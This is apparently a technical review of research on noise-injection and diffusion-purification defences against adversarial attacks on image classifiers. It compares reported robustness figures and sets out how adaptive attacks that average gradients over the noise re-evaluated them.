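When m = 1, the attack is too weak to fool the noise-free network. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the gap from 15.0 to 12.4 percentage points, as the theorem suggests it might, but it makes the network wrong more often under attack. A correlation of −0.9 gives by far the worst bound and the lowest error rate, since it removes most of the noise from the output.

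When m = 0.3, the attack fools the noise-free network, and the aligned noise helps by making the output more random. But since Δ exceeds m, the error probability under attack stays above 50% no matter how strong the noise is.

For a fixed network with two classes, then, if an attack would push an image across the boundary without noise, adding noise to the last layer can only lower the probability of error from 1 towards 1/2. If WCA keeps high accuracy under attack, training with the noise must have increased the margin m relative to Δ. This is possible, because a noisy network needs larger margins to classify clean images reliably. However, it could also get larger margins by enlarging all its features, which would raise Δ by the same factor and make the attack no harder.

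### The training loss

WCA trains only on clean images and minimises:

L_C − (sum over classes i) ln( wᵢᵀΣwᵢ ) + λ · wᵀw

L_C is the ordinary classification loss, which Eustratiadis and colleagues compute with the noise added. The second term rewards noise that varies most along the weight vectors. They found that the logarithm made training converge more reliably, since it keeps the reward from growing much faster than L_C. Raising wᵢᵀΣwᵢ from 1 to 2 increases the reward as much as raising it from 10 to 20.

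The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without it, training could increase the reward by making w longer, which leaves the bound unchanged because doubling w quadruples wᵀΣw but also doubles Δ. Eustratiadis and colleagues apply the penalty to the covariance matrix as well, since otherwise the noise could grow without limit.

They also tried fixed limits on the sizes of w and Σ instead of a penalty. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 53.2% with the limits and 71.4% with the penalty. It fell to 41.6% when they trained the network first, froze it and then learned the noise. They take this as evidence that the weights and the noise have to adapt to each other.

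No term in the loss controls Δ directly. The penalty limits the final layer's weights, but the earlier layers can still amplify a small change to the image into a large change in the features. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by adding noise to the input, where the network has not yet amplified the perturbation. Its certificate holds for any base classifier, whereas the strength of WCA's bound depends on how tightly Δ is limited.

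Eustratiadis and colleagues tested the bound on a linear classifier, for which Δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights and PGD can find the best possible attack. They reduced MNIST images of zeros and ones to 32 features, added noise to the features and attacked the classifier with PGD. Accuracy never fell below the level that the theorem guarantees, and the guarantee remained informative at attack strengths that a person would probably not notice. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the bound is useful for the deep networks in their main experiments.

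### Why not use more independent noise?

Independent noise can also give a high wᵀΣw if the weight vector lies along an axis. With w = (1, 0) and variances of 1.9 and 0.1, wᵀΣw is again 1.9. Eustratiadis and colleagues object that restricting the weights in this way forces a choice between aligning the noise and placing the decision boundaries where they classify best. With a full covariance matrix, the noise can align with weights that point in any direction.

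The objection is weaker than it seems, because the network also learns its features. It could rotate them so that the sum of two old features becomes a single new feature, then add most of its independent noise to that one. If the layer just before the noise is linear, the rotated network has exactly the same output distribution, reward and penalty as the network with correlated noise. Full covariance would then make no new networks possible, though it might help gradient descent find good ones. A nonlinear function between that layer and the noise would break the exact equivalence.

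A defender could also add more noise. Raising both variances to 1.9 gives wᵀΣw = 1.9 for every unit-length weight vector, without any correlation. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. Its loss rewards the logarithm of each feature's noise strength and sets no upper limit. Yang and colleagues argue that the noise won't grow out of control, because the reward for increasing it shrinks as it grows. Like WCA, their method uses only clean images and penalises large weights, and they reported higher accuracy under PGD than WCA had. The bound therefore gives a reason to want more noise in the output, whether it comes from correlation or from larger variances.

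The bound also favours increasing a quantity that structured gradient regularisation penalises. For a linear score, the gradient g points along w, so Roth and colleagues' penalty, gᵀΣg, is proportional to the wᵀΣw that WCA rewards. Roth and colleagues take Σ from actual attacks and train the network, which has no noise once finished, to ignore changes of that kind. WCA instead learns Σ so that the noise is large compared with any change the attacker can make to the output.

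### Rotating the noise to enlarge a certificate

Correlated noise has a more straightforward use in certification. In *ANCER*, the noise has a separate variance for each pixel value, so the certified ellipsoid can stretch only along the pixel axes. In *RANCER*, Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023) wanted regions that could extend in any direction. The guarantee for a full covariance matrix already existed, so they needed only a practical way to choose the matrix.

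They write Σ = UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are directions and the diagonal matrix D holds the variance along each one. Learning U separately for every image would take too much computation, so they use the eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image). Earlier work had linked strong curvature to weak robustness, so they aim to put more noise in the directions where the loss curves most. They then adjust D to maximise the volume of the certified region.

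A certified region extends furthest where the noise is strongest, so this approach directs protection towards the classifier's weakest directions. But strong noise in those directions is also likely to reduce the votes for the correct class, and a region with a larger volume doesn't necessarily extend further in its narrowest direction. Rumezhak and colleagues nevertheless report better ℓ2 certified accuracy than *ANCER* on CIFAR-10. Like *ANCER*, their system needs a memory of certified regions, but checking for conflicts is harder with rotated ellipsoids because each pair requires solving a small optimisation problem.

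The size of the covariance matrix is another obstacle. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the matrix has about 22.7 billion entries. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* also gives a guarantee for correlated noise, but cites this size as a practical limitation. Its guarantee also requires Σ to be invertible, so every direction must receive some noise. Otherwise, an attacker could move along a direction without noise, where the certificate covers no distance. CNI's matrix is invertible as long as every entry of Λ is positive, but VVᵀ alone would not be.

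### Measuring the noise instead of learning it

Neuroscience led Preble and colleagues to correlated noise. Neurons in the cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing, while sensory neurons closer to the eye or ear respond much more consistently. Because of this difference, some researchers suspect that the variability in the cortex is useful.

One theory of its use, the sign rule, holds that noise correlations should have the opposite sign to signal correlations. Suppose two neurons both fire more for one image than for another, and the brain adds their responses. If their noise is negatively correlated, most of it cancels in the sum. This corresponds to the −0.9 correlation in the table above, which gives the least output noise and the worst value for WCA's bound.

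*The Role of Cortical Varibility in Supporting Few-shot Generalization* (Venkatesh et al., 2024) develops a related theory of how variability helps an animal learn from a few examples. Examples of the same thing vary more in some ways than in others, and the theory predicts that the best noise has a covariance proportional to that natural variation. With two classes, the noise should also shrink in the direction of w, perpendicular to the decision boundary. In the visual cortex of mice, variability aligned with the variation within a class, and it shrank in a task-specific direction when the animals engaged with the task. Noise with suitable correlations also helped an artificial network recognise rotated images.

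Preble and colleagues extended this experiment to adversarial attacks. Unlike CNI and WCA, their method doesn't learn the covariance by gradient descent. They trained a small network with three convolution layers and three fully connected ones on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They attacked the training images and recorded how far each attack shifted the activations in a chosen layer, usually the second.
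2. They calculated the covariance matrix of these shifts and added 0.0001 to each diagonal entry for numerical stability.
3. They scaled the matrix to a chosen average variance per activation.
4. They froze the network up to that layer, added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer's activations, and retrained the later layers on clean images.

The measurement resembles the one Roth and colleagues made in 2018, but it uses activations instead of pixels, and real noise instead of a penalty. Preble and colleagues expect the noise to "pad the margin". It spreads the training points out where attacks move the activations a long way, so the retrained boundary has to lie farther away, and it is weak where attacks move them little, which keeps the classes from blurring into each other.

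A two-feature example shows what correlation contributes. Suppose two classes differ on average only in the first feature, and each class has a variance of 0.1 in both. If we add noise with covariance Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to:

(S + Σ)⁻¹ · (μ₁ − μ₂)

S is the covariance within each class, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages. With independent noise of variance 1, the weights are (1, 0), so the classifier uses only the first feature. If attacks tend to move both features together, and the noise does too with a correlation of 0.9, the weights become (1, −0.82). The classifier now subtracts 0.82 times the second feature from the first, so an attack that raises both by the same amount has only 18% of its former effect.

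However, an attack that raises the first feature and lowers the second by the same amount now has 1.82 times its former effect. An attacker who knows about the retraining can look for directions in which the model has become more vulnerable, so the covariance of past attacks may not describe future attacks well.

The measured covariance also doesn't quite match the theory. In theory, there should be little noise perpendicular to the decision boundary, but an attack succeeds by pushing activations across that boundary, so the shifts it causes tend to include the direction the noise should avoid. Retraining may partly resolve this if the original network relied on a fragile direction and can learn to use a better one. Preble and colleagues found that the noise reduced clean accuracy and concluded that they had probably not found its ideal shape.

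They present the method as a proof of concept, not as the best available defence. Under PGD with ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it kept 57% accuracy, compared with 74% for adversarial training. The method appeals to them on biological grounds because it uses only the activity of a single layer, and because Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger, might shape noise in a similar way. But the method needs matched pairs of clean and attacked images, and they acknowledge that a brain is unlikely to estimate its noise from such pairs.

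## Does the benefit of independent noise survive attacks that average out the noise?

Averaging gradients over many noise draws strengthens an attack on a noisy network, so some loss of accuracy is expected. The noise is useful only if the network is still more accurate under attack than the same network trained without noise. Few researchers have made that comparison. The earliest re-test of a Gaussian defence didn't need averaging, because the defence used noise only during training.

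### Early breaks

Zantedeschi and colleagues, who trained networks on noisy images and capped the activations, had relied on FGSM and close variants for their white-box tests. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its published description and ran the stronger C&W attack on 1,000 test images. For each image, the attack looked for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. It succeeded every time. Since C&W has no fixed budget, the average ℓ2 size of the change is more informative than the success rate:

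| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Capped activations | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Training on noise alone increased the distance by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. There was no noise at prediction time to mislead the attacker, so this gain suggests that training on noise regularises a network slightly. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training increases the distance by much more.

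Later defenders did average over their noise, but that isn't enough if the attack pursues the wrong goal. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences, including two that add noise to an image to detect whether someone has tampered with it. One of these detectors, The Odds are Odd, compares the network's raw class scores on the image with its scores on noisy copies. For the predicted class y and any other class i, it computes:

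E[ zᵢ − z_y on noisy copies ] + ( z_y − zᵢ on the image itself )

The detector flags an image when the total is large. C&W produces images close to the decision boundary, so noise easily changes their class and the first term is large. PGD produces images that the network classifies with unusual confidence, so the second term is large. Adding EOT to PGD makes the images withstand noise, but the network still classifies them with too much confidence. The detector's designers had tested this attack and still reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

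Tramèr and colleagues instead took a clean image from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's scores match those of the clean one. The classifier got every attacked image wrong, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the score-matching objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

The other detector accepts an image only if its predicted class stays the same under noise and a further attack can change that class within a few steps. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet without averaging gradients, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

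Both detectors use noise to inspect an image, so their failure is weak evidence about noise injected into a network's layers. But it does show that a defence can do well against EOT and still be easy to break.

### Parametric Noise Injection with averaged gradients

He, Rakin and Fan had defended PNI with a checklist of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues associated with gradient masking:

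1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
5. A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

PNI shows none of the checklist's signs of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the checklist to rule out masking, including those on PNI, Learn2Perturb and WCA. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the checklist might miss some cases.

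The checklist can catch a defence that destroys the gradient but miss Gaussian noise, which makes the gradient unreliable without making it useless. If each draw gives the right sign slightly more than half the time, many steps still do better than one, an attacker with the gradient still does better than one without it, and a larger budget still helps, so the defence can pass.

Popovic and colleagues re-tested PNI on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They adversarially trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with and without PNI. Their PGD attack took ten steps from each of five random starting points, and the stronger version averaged 25 gradients at each step. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255. "Per layer", "per channel" and "per element" describe how finely training could adjust the noise strength.

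| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, 25 gradients averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without PNI | 78.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% (no noise to average) |
| Noise on weights, per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise on weights, per channel | 82.5% | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| Noise on weights, per element | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Noise on activations, per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| Noise on activations, per channel | 81.9% | 55.9% | 43.3% |

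When the attacker averaged out the noise, PNI's standard form, which uses one noise strength per layer of weights, went from an apparent gain of 9.7 points to a loss of 6.4. At ε = 2/255, the network without PNI kept 65.4% accuracy, while the five PNI versions kept between 59.0% and 62.7% under the averaging attack.

They also fine-tuned a transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with PNI on the weights of one layer in each block. At ε = 4/255, the transformer without PNI had 27.2% accuracy under PGD. With the noise strength set per layer, accuracy was 31.1% under ordinary PGD and 25.9% when the attacker averaged five gradients. Across both budgets and all three ways of setting the noise strength, PNI lowered the transformer's accuracy under the averaged attack by 1.1 to 1.7 points.

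PNI still helped in seven of the sixteen comparisons that used one-step FGSM with averaged gradients. Six of these involved the transformer versions, which gained 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the seventh involved ResNet-50 with noise set per weight at ε = 4/255, which gained 1.1 points. Under PGD with averaging, the stronger attack, PNI lost all sixteen comparisons.

If PNI only hid the gradient, averaging out the noise should have lowered accuracy to that of the network without noise. Accuracy fell further, which suggests that the noise harmed training, probably by weakening the attack that produces the training images. Tramèr and colleagues suspected the same problem in ME-Net, a defence that randomly discards pixels. Combining ME-Net with adversarial training gave a less robust model than adversarial training alone, presumably because the training attack didn't average over the randomness.

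This explanation also accounts for the rise in clean accuracy that He, Rakin and Fan credited to regularisation. In the re-test, clean accuracy rose in all sixteen comparisons while robustness to the averaged attack fell, as we would expect from training on weaker adversarial images. Such training would also explain why most of He, Rakin and Fan's networks became less robust than the noise-free baseline once they switched the noise off.

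The size of the loss may depend on the training method. To save computation, Popovic and colleagues used fast adversarial training, which attacks each image in a single step, so each training image reflects just one noise draw. PNI's designers used seven steps, which partly average the noise. This may be why Jeddi and colleagues found that averaging lowered PNI's score on CIFAR-10 by only a point or so, compared with 16 points here. But Popovic and colleagues compared PNI with a noise-free network trained in the same way, and their result is strong evidence that PNI's score under ordinary PGD can't be trusted. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, though they accept that it may still miss some cases of masking.

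### Fresh noise at prediction time

Averaging may be unable to remove all the protection. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that the attacker computes a perturbation δ from one set of noise draws, but the defender classifies the perturbed input with another. The gradient for the defender's draws points in a different direction, so δ doesn't take the shortest route to the decision boundary.

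They first consider a classifier whose scores change linearly with the image. The distance to the boundary with a wrong class c, measured along δ, is:

r_c = margin_c / ( ‖g_c‖ · cos α_c )

margin_c is the correct class's lead over class c under the defender's draws, g_c is the gradient of that lead, and α_c is the angle between the perturbation δ and the direction in which the lead falls fastest. The attack fails if and only if r_c is greater than the length of δ for every wrong class. If the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 2, a perturbation in the direction of fastest fall needs a length of 0.5, one that is 60° off needs a length of 1.0, and one that is 90° or more off fails at any length.

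For a curved classifier, the denominator also includes (L/2)‖δ‖, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. A large enough r_c then guarantees that the attack fails, but the attack may also fail when r_c is smaller. On Fashion-MNIST, almost no images met this stricter condition as the perturbations grew, whereas the linear formula predicted accuracy well for small perturbations.

More draws give the attacker a better estimate of the average gradient, so the angle shrinks, but not to zero, because the defender's draws are still random. Däubener and Fischer conclude that the attacker can reduce the advantage of randomness but never fully remove it.

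A simple case shows how much of an advantage remains. Suppose the average gradient has length 1 and each draw adds a random part of length 3 at right angles to it. In a space with many dimensions, the random parts of different draws are also almost perpendicular to each other. The typical values are then:

| Attacker's draws | Defender's draws | Angle | Length of defender's gradient | Length × cosine |
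|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84° | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 | 72° | 3.16 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 72° | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 23° | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The last column is the denominator of r_c, so it measures how fast the perturbation reduces the margin. Averaging a hundred draws triples the attacker's effect, and unlimited draws add little more. The angle stays at 72° while the defender uses a single draw. If the defender averages 100 draws, the angle falls to 23°, but the defender's gradient also shortens, so the product doesn't change.

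Däubener and Fischer derive this cancellation and confirm it in experiments. They trained a network with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 on its input and attacked it with a single step based on 100 draws of the noise. Accuracy was 40.6% when the defender used one draw and 39.7% when the defender used 100.

This undermines their argument that the remaining angle protects the network. If misalignment protected the network, the defender would lose protection by averaging, because averaging shrinks the angle towards zero. The remaining 72° only measures how much better an attacker could do by knowing the next draw in advance. At least in the linear case, an attacker who doesn't know that draw can't do better, on average, than to follow the average gradient. Any robustness left after enough averaging must therefore come from the averaged network itself, through larger margins or a shorter average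 gradient.

Noise may produce both. A network with half the noise variance kept 35.9% accuracy under the same attack, about four points less, though its clean accuracy was almost the same. But the attack took only one step, and the experiment did not include a network without noise.

### Diffusion purification

Most recent work on this question concerns diffusion purification, the kind of defence that Yuezhang and Wei tested. The defender adds enough Gaussian noise to drown out a small perturbation, and a diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, which often add a little fresh noise. DiffPure, the best-known version, had an originally reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, even though its classifier had no adversarial training.

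*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) varied the number of PGD steps and the number of noise draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) calculated the exact gradient through every purification step.

| Test of DiffPure | Attack steps | Draws per step | Robust accuracy |
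|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 1 | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 | 20 | 48.93% |
| Du and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 42.75% |

*ADBM* (2024) describes another test with exact gradients and many draws, which gave 45.83% on 512 images. Du and colleagues used 510 images, so a sampling error of about two points could explain much of the difference between the two results.

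The attackers improved their results by using exact gradients as well as averaging. Exact gradients normally require storing every intermediate calculation, which takes too much memory for a long purification process, so earlier attackers used approximations. Du and colleagues stored only the intermediate images and repeated each step's calculations when they needed its gradient. This roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant. When they averaged 20 draws, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy against an attack that treated purification as if it left the image unchanged, but only 41.76% against one that used the exact gradient.

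An older purifier, from Hill, Mitchell and Zhu's *Stochastic Security* (2020), did far worse. It passed each image through 1,500 small steps, each following the gradient of a learned energy function and adding Gaussian noise. The paper reported 54.9% accuracy against an attack that averaged over the noise but approximated the gradient. When the attack averaged the exact gradient instead, a version retrained with smooth activations kept just 6.08%, so the randomness offered very little protection. Hill worked on both papers.

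DiffPure's remaining robust accuracy of 42.75% doesn't depend on unpredictable answers either. Hill and colleagues had argued that a random defence should be judged on its average prediction, because a single draw can be wrong by chance. Du and colleagues followed them by averaging 50 purified copies of each image, which made the predictions nearly deterministic. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.69% with one copy and 42.75% with 50. Under a weaker attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, averaging raised it from 70.00% to 77.65%. Averaging makes the model give its usual answer more consistently, so it helps on images that most draws classify correctly and hurts on the rest.

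Liu and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the robustness to randomness. They gave the attacker the exact noise the defender would use. A purifier that added noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness. One that also added noise while denoising kept much of its robustness unless the attacker knew every draw. This attacker has the same unrealistic advantage as the one in Yuezhang and Wei's experiment, so the result doesn't show that a better estimate of the average gradient would break the defence.

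Yuezhang and Wei also overstate the importance of the low correlation, 0.17, between EOT's perturbation and the best one for a given draw of the noise. The best perturbations for different draws have a correlation of only 0.08 with each other, so no single perturbation can have an average correlation with them above √0.08, or about 0.28. EOT's perturbation reached about 60% of that limit.

Part of the protection doesn't come from randomness. Yuezhang and Wei held the noise fixed and found that purification still brought nearby images closer together, shrinking their average distance from the centre of the group from 1.00 to 0.24. A perturbation therefore tends to be much smaller by the time it reaches the classifier. When they added more noise before denoising, this compression became stronger, and accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3% against an attacker who knew the noise. The Gaussian noise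 helps here by letting the diffusion model discard detail, which is a different benefit from the one PNI's designers claimed for noise inside a classifier.

On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier to 22%, compared with the 40.93% originally reported, but they tested only 100 images. Strong attacks at this scale take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet images with 200 steps and 20 draws per step.

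Some very low scores for purifiers are hard to interpret. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimates a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a diffusion purifier after 100 attack steps on 64 images, but notes that the purifier's randomness can also cause mistakes on images it usually gets right. Du and colleagues warn that an attacker who stops at the first wrong answer may mistake a random error for a successful attack. An attack called DiffAttack had reportedly cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but when the group ran its code and scored the resulting images over 50 purified copies, accuracy was 61.57%.

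*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes to the image. These changes aren't bounded by a standard norm, so the result can't be compared with those at 8/255, but it shows that purifiers can fail completely against changes that resemble natural image content.

Even attacks that use exact gradients and average over the noise may stop too soon. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that clean the screenshots AI agents work from. Continuing the attack to 180 steps on 20 web-shop pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. With so few pages, the second drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

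## Does correlation help, and in which directions should the noise vary?

Three research groups have compared correlated with independent Gaussian noise inside a network, and all three found that correlation usually raised accuracy under attack. Stronger noise can also raise accuracy, whether or not it is correlated, and only Preble and colleagues held the amount of noise fixed. When they rescaled the covariance matrices to the same average variance, full-covariance noise usually gave the best protection. In a control without rescaling, independent (identity-covariance) noise gave the best protection against AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They think this was because it was the strongest noise.

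### Correlated noise on the weights

Zheltonozhskii and colleagues trained networks with PNI's independent noise and with CNI, their correlated version, ten times each. They attacked ResNet-20 with seven steps of PGD and WideResNet-28-4, a wider network, with ten steps. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Clean, PNI | Clean, CNI | PGD, adversarial training only | PGD, PNI | PGD, CNI |
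|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 78.5% | 39.1% | 46.1% | 48.8% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 84.4% | 38.6% | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-100 | 54.0% | 53.7% | 16.7% | 23.7% | 25.0% |

Scores under PGD typically varied by half a point or less between runs, so chance can't explain gains of 1.4 to 2.7 points, but stronger noise might. CNI adds the term VVᵀ to a diagonal matrix, which can only increase the variance. Training sets the size of both parts, and the CNI paper doesn't report the total variance. On ResNet-20, CNI also lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points, as we would expect from stronger noise. The wider network is better evidence for correlation because clean accuracy hardly changed there, although CNI also benefited from an extra penalty on V that needed tuning.

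Moving the correlated noise from the weights to the activations of ResNet-20 gave 83.4% clean accuracy and 45.5% accuracy under PGD, both close to PNI's results. So on this network, correlation may have increased robustness only by lowering clean accuracy.

Raising the rank M, the number of shared noise patterns, improved accuracy under PGD at first and then reduced it. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues suspect that the higher ranks had too many parameters. With the extra columns of V set to zero, a higher-rank matrix can produce the same noise as any lower-rank one, so the decline must come from training.

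The black-box results are mixed. Under NAttack, which uses the model's outputs to learn where adversarial examples lie, CNI kept 48.9% accuracy, PNI 47.2% and adversarial training alone 33.2%. Noisy outputs can disrupt this search, as with ZOO's attack on PNI. Under a transfer attack, which doesn't rely on those outputs, the order reversed, with 58.8% for adversarial training alone, 54.6% for PNI and 54.1% for CNI, so correlated noise did no better than independent noise.

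### Correlated noise in the last layer

Eustratiadis and colleagues reported much larger gains for WCA, which adds noise just before the final classification. They trained one version with a diagonal covariance matrix and one with a full matrix, and averaged gradients over the noise when they attacked each version.

| Dataset | PGD, no defence | PGD, diagonal | PGD, full | FGSM, diagonal | FGSM, full |
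|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 55.9% | 71.4% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 21.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 51.5% |
| SVHN | 23.5% | 40.1% | 85.7% | 45.0% | 87.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12.0% | 37.2% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 65.2% |

The budget was 8/255 for the first three datasets. For Fashion-MNIST, the paper gives 0.3 in one place and 8/255 in another. Clean accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points between the two versions, so correlating the noise had almost no effect on it.

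The 46-point gain on SVHN under PGD is suspiciously large. Some of it may have arisen because the diagonal version trained badly. Under FGSM, that version scored 45.0%, below the undefended network's 55.6%. If the layer that feeds the noise is linear, the network can rotate its features and get the same results from either type of matrix, as explained earlier, so the whole difference would come from how well training went.

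Eustratiadis and colleagues didn't equalise the total noise either, though they used the same penalty strength λ for both versions. If that penalty acts on the entries of L, it equals λ times the total variance, because the squared entries of L add up to the trace of Σ. Multiplying Σ by t then adds C · ln t to the reward for noise, where C is the number of classes, and multiplies the penalty by t. These two terms alone would balance at a total variance of C/λ, whatever the shape of the matrix. But the classification loss also limits the noise, and it does so less when the noise lies in directions that cause few mistakes. A full matrix allows more such directions, so it may have ended up with more noise.

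One result suggests this. With fixed limits instead of the penalty, full covariance scored 53.2% on CIFAR-10, below the 55.9% for diagonal noise with the penalty. But the limits also restricted the weights, and Eustratiadis and colleagues didn't test diagonal noise with the limits, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to weaker noise.

They also trained a two-feature version on Fashion-MNIST to plot the noise. The diagonal noise pulled the weight vectors towards the axes, while the full matrix let them point in any direction. This illustrates their argument for correlation but probably exaggerates it, because two features don't provide enough axes for each of the ten classes to have its own, whereas the networks in the table have 32 features.

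In the linear-classifier test, hidden gradients can't explain any difference, and the classifier can't rotate its features because Eustratiadis and colleagues fixed them in advance. Full covariance was still more robust than diagonal covariance. But telling handwritten zeros from ones is easy, and training again set the strength of the noise. Part of the gain may also come from the noise making answers more random on images that the attack would otherwise always push across the boundary.

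### The comparison with equal variance

Preble and colleagues trained their small Fashion-MNIST network ten times for each type of noise. The results below are for noise in the second layer with an average variance of 2 per activation. Budgets are on a 0-to-1 scale, so 0.10 is about 26/255. The Square attack is a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes.

| Attack | Budget | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
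|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0.10 | 54% | 37% | 26% | – |
| AutoPGD | 0.16 | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 0.16 | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| FGSM | 0.16 | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square | 0.16 | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

Their headline figures for AutoPGD are 55% for full covariance, 34% for diagonal, 24% for identity and 0% without noise. The paper gives the budget as 0.166, but that must be a mistake, because full covariance scored only 33% at the slightly smaller budget of 0.16. The headline figures almost certainly belong to a budget of 0.10, where the results nearly match them.

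Full covariance beat diagonal covariance by 25 points under AutoPGD but by only four under Square, where full covariance helped only at the largest budgets. Square doesn't use gradients, so the white-box gain under AutoPGD could come partly from correlated noise making gradients harder to follow. This is more plausible because Preble and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over noise draws.

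Against weak attacks, diagonal and identity noise did better than full covariance, perhaps because a full matrix overfits to small perturbations. In the first layer, at a budget of 0.10, diagonal noise kept 56% accuracy, identity 50% and full 49%. Full covariance did best only at 0.20. Preble and colleagues suggest that attacks on this layer may target individual neurons, which larger variances alone can protect, but they didn't test this. The choice of layer matters as much as the correlations. At a budget of 0.10, diagonal noise in the first layer did slightly better than full covariance in the second.

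Noise of equal variance can also disrupt the classifier by different amounts. When Preble and colleagues measured the covariance from attacks, full-covariance noise produced a higher training loss than diagonal or identity noise of the same variance. It put more of its variance in directions that the classifier relied on, so it acted like stronger noise. Comparing the types of noise at equal clean accuracy would control for this.

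Everyday image changes give a fairer test, because the training losses were almost identical for all three types of noise and no attacker was following a gradient. When the noise was based on motion blur, full covariance gave 64% accuracy on heavily blurred images, compared with 29% for diagonal noise and 30% for no noise. Correlated noise can therefore train a network to ignore a particular kind of change, but noise based on one kind of distortion usually did little against another.

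Noise based on attacks transferred much better. Covariances from AutoPGD, PGD and FGSM were nearly interchangeable, though one from Square did worse against strong white-box attacks. Even a covariance measured from images with ordinary Gaussian noise worked. Against AutoPGD, it scored 69% at a budget of 0.04 and 33% at 0.18, compared with 72% and 25% for a covariance from AutoPGD.

So the useful correlations may come more from the network than from the attack. Small independent noise η on the image shifts a layer's activations by about Jη, where J is the matrix of the activations' derivatives with respect to the pixels. If the noise on each pixel has variance σ², the shifts have covariance σ²JJᵀ. The shifts are correlated even though the pixel noise is not, because many activations depend on the same pixels. Adding correlated noise to the second layer can therefore approximate adding independent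 noise to the image.

Independent noise added directly to the image generally protected better against weak and moderate attacks, while noise with full covariance in the second layer protected better against strong ones. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but the shape of the second-layer noise then mattered much less.

Preble and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, adding noise after its first block. At the best noise strength for each attack budget, full covariance was again significantly better at 4/255 and 8/255 over four runs.

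### Across the boundary or along it?

Correlation may help by putting noise in the right directions, but researchers disagree about which directions those are. WCA rewards a large wᵀΣw, the variance along the weight vector w, which with two classes is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Venkatesh (2025), in *The Role of Neural Variability in Supporting Few-shot Generalization in Cortex*, argues that the best noise is "infinitesimal" in that direction.

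The two claims rest on different assumptions. WCA's bound limits how much an attack can raise a fixed classifier's error rate when each prediction is random. Venkatesh's theory is about which noise helps a classifier that learns from a few examples do well on new ones.

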